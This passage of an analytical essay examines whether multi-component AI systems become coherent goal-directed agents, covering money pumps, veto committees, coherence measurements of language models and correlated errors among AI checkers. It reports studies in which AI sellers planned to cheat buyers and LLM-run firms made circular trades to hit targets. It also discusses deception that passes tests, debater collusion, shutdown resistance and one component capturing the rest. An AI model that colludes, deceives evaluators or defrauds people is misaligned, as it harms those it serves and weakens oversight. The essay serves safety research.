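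Memory makes the condition harder to apply, because the same system can pass or fail depending on how the researcher draws the diagram. Suppose the planner reads last month's delivery records and moves its orders to a more punctual supplier. If the researcher treats the records as part of the planner's input, the planner's rule hasn't changed and the proposition can apply. But if the researcher models each month separately and treats the records as what the planner has learned, the rule has changed and the proposition doesn't apply.

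Useful summaries often break the condition on information. Suppose the negotiator accepts any offer below $900 a ton, and the simple model records only whether an offer is "cheap", meaning below $1,000. If typical cheap offers fall from $950 to $850, the system goes from refusing offers labelled "cheap" to accepting them. Under the simple model, the system appears to have adapted, although the negotiator's rule never changed. Keeping every detail would avoid this error, but the model would no longer be simple.

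The proposition also offers skeptics limited reassurance, because a composite with fixed rules can still carry out a harmful plan that it learned in training, just as a fixed chess program can still win games. Jørgensen and colleagues see more promise in narrower uses, such as in safety proposals where two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. A proof that the debaters can't form a collective agent would help rule out collusion.

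### What the answer depends on

Two components with identical goals may still not count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to two components that each choose between an old and a new order format. Each receives 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep using it indefinitely. A single agent controlling both would switch them to the new format, so the pair is not a collective agent under the best-response definition.

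If each component instead assumes that its partner will adapt to whatever it does, both choose the new format, and the pair can be modelled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the usual assumption about rationality may not suit AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters. Systems built from copies of one model could therefore act as one agent more readily than groups of people with the same incentives.

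The method also describes where a group settles, not how it gets there, and learning agents can keep adjusting to each other in cycles and never settle. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a realistic composite. The actor-critic case has one decision, the voting simulation runs on a laptop within minutes, and neither involves a language model.

### Measures built for single models

Researchers have several ways to measure how strongly a single system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better a utility function predicts its choices than random guessing does. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

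A researcher could apply this measure to the purchasing system by treating all four components as one decision-maker and its orders as the decisions. Any system whose choices involve no chance gets the highest score for "pursuing" its own actions, so the researcher has to pick outcomes beyond the orders themselves. Someone who tested only for low costs could miss the drift toward the largest supplier. The calculation also requires knowing what would happen under other buying rules, which a company could simulate more easily than test on real suppliers. The score covers only the circumstances of the test, so a researcher looking for a system-level goal would have to repeat the test in different circumstances.

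Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how fully a model uses its abilities for an assigned goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The study estimates the model's abilities from separate subtasks. In one experiment, models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

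Each component's job in a composite system is already a subtask. If random buying would save nothing, the components' separate test results imply that the system could save $100,000, and it saves $60,000, then it scores 0.6. But it might have missed the other $40,000 because of lost messages or poor planning rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Everitt and colleagues also test only the goal in the prompt, so their measure wouldn't detect a goal that nobody assigned.

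Looking inside the system can explain some apparent failures. When Arghal and colleagues compared their agent's moves with the map they had decoded from its internal activity, an average of 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on that map. The agent was often pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. In a composite system, the components may have conflicting information. If the forecaster's records show that a supplier is reliable but the negotiator's messages suggest that it is about to close, placing an order with it may make sense given the forecaster's information but not the negotiator's. Researchers would have to find out which information led to the order before they could judge its purpose.

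One recent measure, from Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), does apply to groups of language models. It looks for information that the agents carry jointly but none carries alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the experiments, in which groups of ten agents made guesses and learned only whether the group's result was too high or too low. Groups without special instructions carried a good deal of joint information, but their members showed little alignment toward the shared target. Performance improved only when the agents both complemented each other and worked toward the same target. A group can therefore carry joint information without pursuing a common goal.

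## Whether competition removes inconsistency

An AI system made of many parts might start without a consistent goal and acquire one under competition. Critics argue that a system whose choices contradict each other wastes money that a consistent rival would keep. They expect companies to fix or replace such systems until all those that remain choose as if they were maximizing something. If the critics are right, Drexler's point that rational parts need not form a rational whole holds only for systems that haven't competed for long.

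### A voting cycle as a money pump

In the earlier circular vote on suppliers, majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the factory has a contract with A, and a trader offers to exchange it for a similar contract with another supplier. Each swap costs $1,000, and every component would pay that much for a supplier it ranks higher.

| Swap offered | For | Against | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
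| A for C | negotiator, checker | forecaster | 1 |
| C for B | forecaster, negotiator | checker | 2 |
| B for A | forecaster, checker | negotiator | 3 |

The factory has A again but has lost 3 units. All three components would rather have kept A and the money, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson (2022) uses such pumps to defend every condition of expected utility theory. Wlodek Rabinowicz stresses that the exploiter in these arguments knows no more than the victim. The trader here only needs to know how the components vote and needs no special knowledge of steel.

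The system could avoid the loss by looking ahead to the third swap and refusing the first. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but argues that other versions work even on agents who look ahead.

The company could also limit its losses cheaply by forbidding any swap to a supplier that the majority ranks below one the factory has already held. Starting from A, the system would pay 1 unit for C and then refuse B, because the majority ranks B below A. The trader would earn only one fee. But the votes would still be circular, and the factory's final supplier would depend on its first. It would move from A to C, from B to A, or from C to B. So competition could eliminate the pump without producing a consistent ranking.

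### Vetoes stop the pump

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a more general way to avoid exploitation in *Why Subagents?* (2019), where "subagents" are the members of a group or the parts of a mind. If every component can veto a swap, the factory keeps its current supplier and the trader earns nothing, because each supplier is one component's first choice and that component vetoes any move away from it.

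This composite has incomplete preferences. It doesn't rank either A or B above the other, but it isn't indifferent between them either. An indifferent buyer would switch from A to B for a discount of one dollar, whereas the forecaster, which ranks A first, might veto B even at a discount of $500. A utility function can't describe this, because it would have to give A and B either different numbers, which would rank one above the other, or equal numbers, which would make the composite switch for any discount. The supplier it ends up with also depends on the order of the trader's offers. If it started with a supplier D that all three components ranked last, it would accept whichever of A, B and C the trader offered first, and then keep it.

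Wentworth argued that a veto committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. If competition only selects against systems that lose resources, it could therefore produce committees as easily as single maximizers. His main example was a financial market, which is very hard to drain of resources through a series of trades but has no utility function, because the trades it accepts depend on who holds the wealth. Nate Soares gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), in which Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Their market will trade 10,000 mushrooms for 25,000 peppers if Alice owns almost everything, but not if Bob does.

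This result supports the skeptics' case. A composite whose checker can refuse the negotiator's proposals is close to a veto committee, so it could survive competition without having a single goal, provided that not losing money is enough to survive.

### Contracts between components

Veto committees also turn down good deals. Suppose one offer, for cheap steel with sloppy paperwork, is worth +3 to the negotiator and −1 to the checker. Another, for expensive packaging with excellent paperwork, is worth −1 to the negotiator and +3 to the checker. The checker vetoes the steel and the negotiator vetoes the packaging. If they had accepted both, each would have gained 2. A rival system that accepts both will do better, even though neither system can be money-pumped.

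Soares makes this argument in the dialogue, and it changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a coauthor conclude that members of a veto committee have an incentive to make contracts until the group acts as a single maximizer.

The negotiator and the checker can also benefit from an agreement when only one of the two offers will arrive. If each offer is equally likely, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever arrives, and each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the steel offer is much more likely, the checker would lose by this agreement. They can instead agree to accept the steel offer only some of the time, chosen at random, and always accept the other. For example, if the steel offer has a 90% chance of arriving and they accept it one time in five, the negotiator expects to gain 0.44 and the checker 0.12, so both should still agree.

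*Why Not Subagents?* generalizes the argument with an example about pizza. Two people both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Each agrees to give up that veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy just as often as before, so the only change is more pepperoni and less mushroom. Whenever a group's preferences have such a gap, some similar contract improves on them, so only preferences without these gaps are stable.

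The argument assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that bargaining doesn't break down. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. Wentworth and his coauthor consider this realistic if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. That case is also the most likely to apply to AI composites. The negotiator and the checker don't need to sign a contract if an engineer keeps adjusting the checker's strictness to raise the system's total score.

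Whether the engineer should do this depends on what the veto is for. If the checker's −1 represents a mild dislike of untidy forms, the company is better off trading the veto away. If it represents buying from a sanctioned country, the company wants the veto to hold however large the discount, and the "sure gain" is a gain for the components but not for the company. To keep a checker as a safeguard, a developer therefore has to exclude it from such deals and accept losing some profitable orders.

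Real groups often don't make the contracts that the theory recommends. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that most economists think most real markets can't be summarized by a single utility maximizer, and jokes that someone should be getting rich by arranging the missing contracts. In the dialogue, Soares expects very capable AI systems to take sure gains, but agrees that many current systems are worse at taking them than at avoiding money pumps.

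### What a consistent group has to maximize

If the members do reach a fully consistent arrangement, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes what it looks like. The theorem assumes the following:

- Each member's preferences among lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
- The members and the group assign the same probabilities to events.
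- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from an added constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and none oppose, all the weights can be positive.

With equal weights, the purchasing system would accept each offer even without the other, since each adds up to +2. If the checker's utility had a weight of 4, the steel offer would be worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the packaging offer −1 + 12 = 11, so the system would accept only the packaging. The system is consistent with either set of weights, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use. The members have to bargain over the weights, or someone has to set them. Soares accepts this, and suggests that capable agents would settle on weights by what each of them considers fair.

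Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group is consistent, so it can't explain why a group would become consistent, though critics sometimes cite it as a reason to expect groups to become maximizers. The circular vote and the veto committee both violate this assumption, because the vote's preferences aren't transitive and the committee's aren't complete. Composites may also fail the theorem's condition on probabilities, since their components often have different information. Even when the theorem applies, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its components' utilities, so it extends no further into the future than theirs do.

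### Whether any theorem forces consistency

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the whole line of argument. For years, writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its four conditions and does not concern losing money. Other results show that inconsistent probabilities are exploitable, but they don't constrain preferences. A third kind does deal with inferior strategies, but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

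Thornley's main target is completeness. In the money pump for completeness, an agent prefers contract A to A−, the same contract on slightly worse terms, but has no preference between B and either of them. The agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with a worse contract than it started with, but its preferences never force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It can then swap A for B, but will refuse to swap B for A−. If the agent's preferences are otherwise consistent and it knows which offers are coming, this policy protects it from every pump of this kind without making it act against a preference.

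Thornley's policy also partly answers the argument about missed gains. The veto committee accepts only swaps that it prefers, so it refuses both the steel and the packaging. Under Thornley's policy, the system may accept the steel, because the components disagree about whether that is an improvement, and then accept the packaging. Unlike a contract, though, the policy doesn't guarantee that the system will accept both.

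Some critics of Thornley's argument offered a small theorem of the kind he said didn't exist. If an agent can always name the price it would pay to move from one situation to another, and no one can pump it, its preferences are transitive. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it only rules out cycles, and an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences. Critics also replied that an agent with no preference between two options won't object if a trader swaps them in whichever direction completes a pump. But an agent can lack a preference between two contracts and still object to losing money.

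A better reply is that Thornley's policy makes an agent look more and more like a maximizer. Every option the agent turns down limits what it may choose later, so after enough offers an observer might not be able to tell it from an agent with complete preferences. The panel with a binding record of past verdicts became more consistent in a similar way. But two copies of such a system with different histories could settle on different rankings, so it would be hard to predict either copy's goal from its design.

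Thornley has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proposes training agents to have them, so that the agents stay useful without resisting shutdown. The contracts described in *Why Not Subagents?* threaten this proposal, as the paper says.

Thornley seems right that logic alone doesn't force advanced AI to be consistent, and one of his critics agreed that the theorems can't show that AI is dangerous without a separate reason to think it will pursue goals. But the argument from competition requires only that inconsistency be a disadvantage in practice, which doesn't take a theorem about every possible agent.

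### Who would run the pump

Language models contradict themselves in ways that a trader could exploit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then calculated how much a trader could be certain to win by betting at those probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. It exploits inconsistent beliefs, much as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. One model gave a probability of 40.00% to a moderate fall, 38.33% to a moderate rise, and 81.67% to "one or the other". A trader who bought $1 bets on the fall and the rise and sold a $1 bet on the combination would pay about 78 cents, receive about 82, and keep the difference regardless of the result.

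The guaranteed profit from trading against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits are hypothetical measures of inconsistency, since nobody traded against the models. Averaging several answers helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts. Its contradictions mostly recurred from one attempt to the next, which would make them easier for a trader to exploit.

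Consistency depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself when it answered the 14 questions about a stock in separate sessions, but almost all the inconsistency disappeared when it answered them in one prompt. Composites often resemble the separate sessions, because they divide questions among components that don't see each other's answers. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking felt optimistic about the stock, also made the forecasts less consistent, in some cases about ten times less. The components of a composite constantly receive remarks from each other.

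The evidence on preferences is mixed. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models mostly avoided cyclic preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five newer models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 60% of cases, a model's choices within a set fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The most consistent model, GPT-5.2, did this in 10 of the 12 sets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models responded coherently to the economic content of their options, but that economically irrelevant features of the menu could also affect their choices. A seller might exploit that by rearranging the menu.

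The usual way to turn one model into a composite is to assign roles, which may make its choices less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods more consistently than people do. It also cites a finding that giving a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduces this kind of consistency.

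AI agents are also willing to exploit weaknesses. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed the intentions of AI sellers in a simulated online market. Although the sellers had no instructions to cheat, all of them planned to take advantage of buyers just before the market closed, when a bad reputation no longer mattered, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers knew more than their customers about what the customers needed, as a mechanic does. The sellers got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because AI buyers looked mostly at prices.

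However, a buyer who always prefers the lowest price has consistent preferences, and these sellers would cheat that buyer too. Buyers in such markets lose because they are naive or badly informed. Competition would favor buyers who check what they receive, whether or not their choices fit a single ranking. None of these experiments set a trader against a group with circular votes.

How often a composite deals with outsiders, and how much they can see, also matters. A composite that trades thousands of times a day with strangers gives them many chances to discover a cycle. The purchasing system signs a few contracts a month with suppliers who never see its internal votes, so it could remain inconsistent for years without anyone noticing.

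### What developers and markets select for

People don't choose AI systems for consistency alone. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training methods grade each answer separately. Training therefore penalizes a contradiction between two answers only if a grader marks one of them down. Pres and colleagues think consistency could emerge from such training, but only with sufficient scale and enough data, and they propose rewarding it directly.

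*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) argues that scale alone would not remove inconsistency. Half of a model's training text might come from people who say supplier A is reliable, and half from people who deny it. Suppose the first group writes 60% of the formal reports and the second writes 60% of the casual messages. A model that predicts this text perfectly will treat A as 60% likely to be reliable when the question is formal and 40% likely when it is casual. A trader could ask formally and sell the model a $1 bet on A's reliability for 60 cents, then ask casually and buy it back for 40, keeping 20 cents. In a composite, the forecaster's reports and the negotiator's chat messages could produce the same gap.

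Selecting for scores can still improve consistency as a side effect. In the stock experiment, models with more consistent forecasts were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this could simply be because better models are better at both. Andrews cites stronger evidence from a study in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced exploitable contradictions, although the training didn't target them. This supports the critics on beliefs. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a forecaster with perfectly consistent probabilities may still have no preferences. The Llama results weakly suggest that training can make preferences less consistent, since the few violations occurred only in the versions that Meta had trained to chat and follow instructions.

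Selecting directly for consistency can produce uninformative models. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, for example, never contradicts itself about a negation. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader that bet on their contradictions. Training cut the profit from contradictory answers about a statement and its negation roughly a hundredfold, but half of the first runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. Adding a reward for well-calibrated probabilities fixed this. Competition among companies would not reward uninformative consistency, because customers pay for useful answers.

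For the same reason, a good deal of inconsistency may survive competition. Suppose the system with circular votes loses $3,000 a month to traders, but its three different models together save $50,000 more than a rival with a single consistent ranking. The inconsistent system would still outcompete the rival. Competition would remove the cycle only if the cycle cost more than the benefits that came with it and the company couldn't stop the losses with a simple rule against repeated swaps.

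Competition can reward circular trades if the score is badly chosen. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates an economy of firms run by language models. Under pressure to meet targets, some of the firms carried out circular trades, a scheme familiar from human accounting fraud. If three firms sell the same coffee around a circle, each can report a sale although the coffee ends up where it started. The factory in the money pump made the same kind of round trip by mistake, whereas a firm with a sales target makes it on purpose. An owner who selects firms by reported sales will keep the ones that do this.

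Competition inside a composite can favor specialists over a single agent in charge of everything. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), AI agents competed for control in an internal market while the system kept revising their prompts, and a generalist agent lost to specialists. Feedback gave the specialists more precise rules for their narrow jobs, whereas each revision of the generalist's prompt mostly added more general caution. The market therefore preserved the division of labor that skeptics like. But specialists can still serve one consistent objective if the market rewards them all by the same score.

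## Whether more capable AI is more coherent

Capability, like competition, may be a source of coherence. The classic story of dangerous AI assumes that a system far more intelligent than people would also pursue its goals far more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this, and his main counterexample was people.

### A survey of animals, people, machines and organizations

In 2023, he put the question to 14 volunteers with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and machines alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

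Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge both whether a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior and whether the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first because its goal is simple. A large company has many goals, but could still pursue them without its departments working against each other. The volunteers may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans.

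Sohl-Dickstein speculated that organizations' internal rules might let many people pursue a goal more coherently than one person can. If so, he suggested, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful. A composite would then be more coherent than its components, as the critics expect. But the survey is weak evidence for comparisons between people and organizations, since at least one volunteer ranked every organization as smarter than every person because organizations consist of people.

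### Measuring how models fail

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured the coherence of AI models instead of relying on these opinions. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each task. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For each model, they calculated error incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias.

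Error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise while the model improves. Suppose a new model cuts squared bias from 0.30 to 0.03 and variance from 0.20 to 0.07. Its total error falls from 0.50 to 0.10, but its error incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

Across all tasks, error incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run.

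Model size had no such regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Google's larger Gemma 3 models also made less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but Meta's larger Llama 3 models did not.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. After training, each network took 2,048 steps on its own from many starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and bias shrank much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue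 it reliably. If the same is true of advanced AI, its remaining failures should be lapses rather than steady pursuit of some other goal.

The online critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the small networks failed because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about capable systems with the wrong goal.

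### What the measure leaves out

The critique's main objection is that error incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, which is perfectly coherent. A very accurate model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores almost 1, although it might be extremely good at achieving its goals. One of the paper's authors replied that the second model would still be much safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. That would matter for composites, since copies with different unintended goals are less likely to work together toward any of them.

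The two sides also disagree about deception. An AI that behaves well in tests and pursues another goal afterward would show almost no bias in the tests. The author replied that deception counts as bias, because a deceptive AI consistently produces an outcome people don't want. This is right in principle, but tests reveal this bias only if they include the circumstances in which the AI acts on its goal.

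Another objection is that models may reason longer simply because a question is hard. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs was about as accurate as the shorter half but had much higher error incoherence. This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But a long argument can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than from how models think. And when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

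The researchers conceded that "incoherence" had confused readers and changed the term to "error-incoherence". Their revised summary calls its relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, so it can't show much about open-ended or hidden goals.

In their most important concession, Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify the wrong training objective, that mistake will come to account for most of the error as models improve. Better training reduces variance and brings a model closer to its objective, but it doesn't correct the objective. The purchasing system's negotiator has a badly chosen objective, because the company scores it on discounts from list price. A more capable negotiator would win those discounts more reliably, and the drift toward the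 largest supplier would become more regular.

### Evidence from later studies

The models in the study date from summer 2025 or earlier. Later studies have mostly measured related properties rather than repeating the experiment on newer models, and their results are mixed.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. On 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. This doesn't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared long reasoning with short reasoning. Althoubi also looked only at wrong answers, which can always match even when a model's variance is high, as when it alternates between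 the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) weakly supports the original finding. Among agents that failed, those whose explanations contained the most reasoning contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for those with the least.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They argue that a coherent model can vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. To rule out both explanations, they wrote 175 questions, such as whether someone who has drunk four beers can drive home. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, took an average of only about 1.06 positions per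 question. Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend when applied to the earlier study's raw data.

These questions were short and had fairly clear answers, so the result doesn't show that the models are coherent on long, difficult tasks. The method did find severe incoherence in models that researchers had trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior. One model trained to write insecure code took about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for AI with bad goals, but a model this inconsistent may not have a stable goal.

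Evidence on choice coherence is also divided. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and others in which larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. But *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found no link between size and coherence across 16 models. It tested whether models preferred an option more when it contained more of what made it attractive. On average, a model ranked all the options correctly in 58% of cases, and some small models did about as well as a version of GPT-5.4.

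### What averaging does to a composite

Even if single models make scattered errors, a composite system can remove much of the scatter by averaging or voting. Hägele and colleagues tested this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

Suppose the purchasing system averages the forecasts of eight copies of one model. If the variance of one copy is v and the noise in any two copies has correlation r, the average of N copies has variance

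(v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to show why adding agents may not make a majority vote reliable. With a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, it gives these results:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
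| Eight copies, independent noise | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Eight copies, noise correlated at 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Separate runs of one model on the same input should have nearly independent noise. The noise becomes correlated if the copies read each other's drafts or all receive the same garbled message from another component. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more copies cannot bring the variance below 0.08.

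The averaged system is more accurate than a single copy, but a larger share of its remaining error is consistent. Skeptics therefore can't infer from the components' scattered failures that the composite's failures will also be scattered. But a consistent error isn't necessarily a goal. If all eight copies overestimate demand in winter, the factory will buy too much steel every winter, but nothing in the system will work to keep the surplus if the company changes its orders.

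Averaging also works only where a system can try something several times before acting. The company can average eight forecasts before placing an order, but it can't average orders it has already placed. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. A composite that passes work down a long chain could therefore be less coherent than its components, while one that votes at every step could be more coherent.

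### Different models make the same mistakes

Averaging copies of one model doesn't reduce the bias because every copy has it. Models from different developers also share many mistakes, which limits how much of the bias a company could cancel by combining them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. If that continues, composites of several developers' models will behave more like composites of copies of one model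 as the models improve.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models on its classification task were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

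Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Results vary by task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of mixed committees were independent enough for majority voting to help.

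Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one component checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

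Choosing a checker from a different model family may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. In their main comparison, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.

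The reason is that shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 0.4, both models accept 10.4% of false claims. Halving the correlation reduces this to 7.2%, and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.6%. A company that wants fewer bad orders to get past its checker may gain more from more accurate models than from models with less correlated errors, although the remaining mistakes will be harder for either model to notice.

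## Whether one component can steer the rest

One part of a composite may be able to take over easily if the other parts have no consistent aims. Suppose the purchasing system's panel votes each month on whether to buy from the largest supplier. Two of its three models vote at random, while the third always votes yes. The panel decides against the supplier only when both of the others vote no, so it votes to buy 75% of the time. The panel therefore seems to favor the largest supplier, although only one of its members does.

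Capture happens when one component's goal comes to determine what the whole composite does. This would give the composite a coherent goal without anyone merging or retraining the parts. The third model would not capture the composite if its two colleagues firmly preferred other suppliers. So capture requires a component with a lasting aim that either meets weak resistance from the others or holds a position of power over them.

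### The orchestrator

The orchestrator is the component most likely to have both the aim of steering the rest and the position to do it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to pursue only their immediate task. He doubts that this will work for a service that allocates the others on a large scale, because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor them for as long as they last. The company might score the purchasing system's planner on the results of a ten-year contract, but it would have no reason to score the forecaster that way. A planner with a goal of its own could pursue that goal through the tasks it assigns.

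Drexler answers that coordination also consists of bounded tasks. He lists asking users what they want, choosing and configuring services, supplying resources, monitoring quality, pooling data and upgrading the services. The company could give each of these jobs to a different component, and none of them would need a ten-year goal. Ngo expected this reply and thought the real disagreement would then be whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one.

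Dividing the job has at least two drawbacks, one of which is lost context. If a different component reviews the ten-year contract each month, each one has only the notes left by earlier reviewers. Those may be enough for routine orders, but not for noticing in the third year that a supplier's excuses have changed.

The other drawback of having several coordinators is that they have to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4 to 16 agents a very simple version of this problem. The agents had to settle on any one of the numbers they started with, and had no preference among them. A group with a leader could have done this in one step, but only 41.6% of the 600 runs without one succeeded, and larger groups did worse. The two models tested were small, and the larger one did much better (67.4% against 15.8%), so today's best models would probably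 find the task easier.

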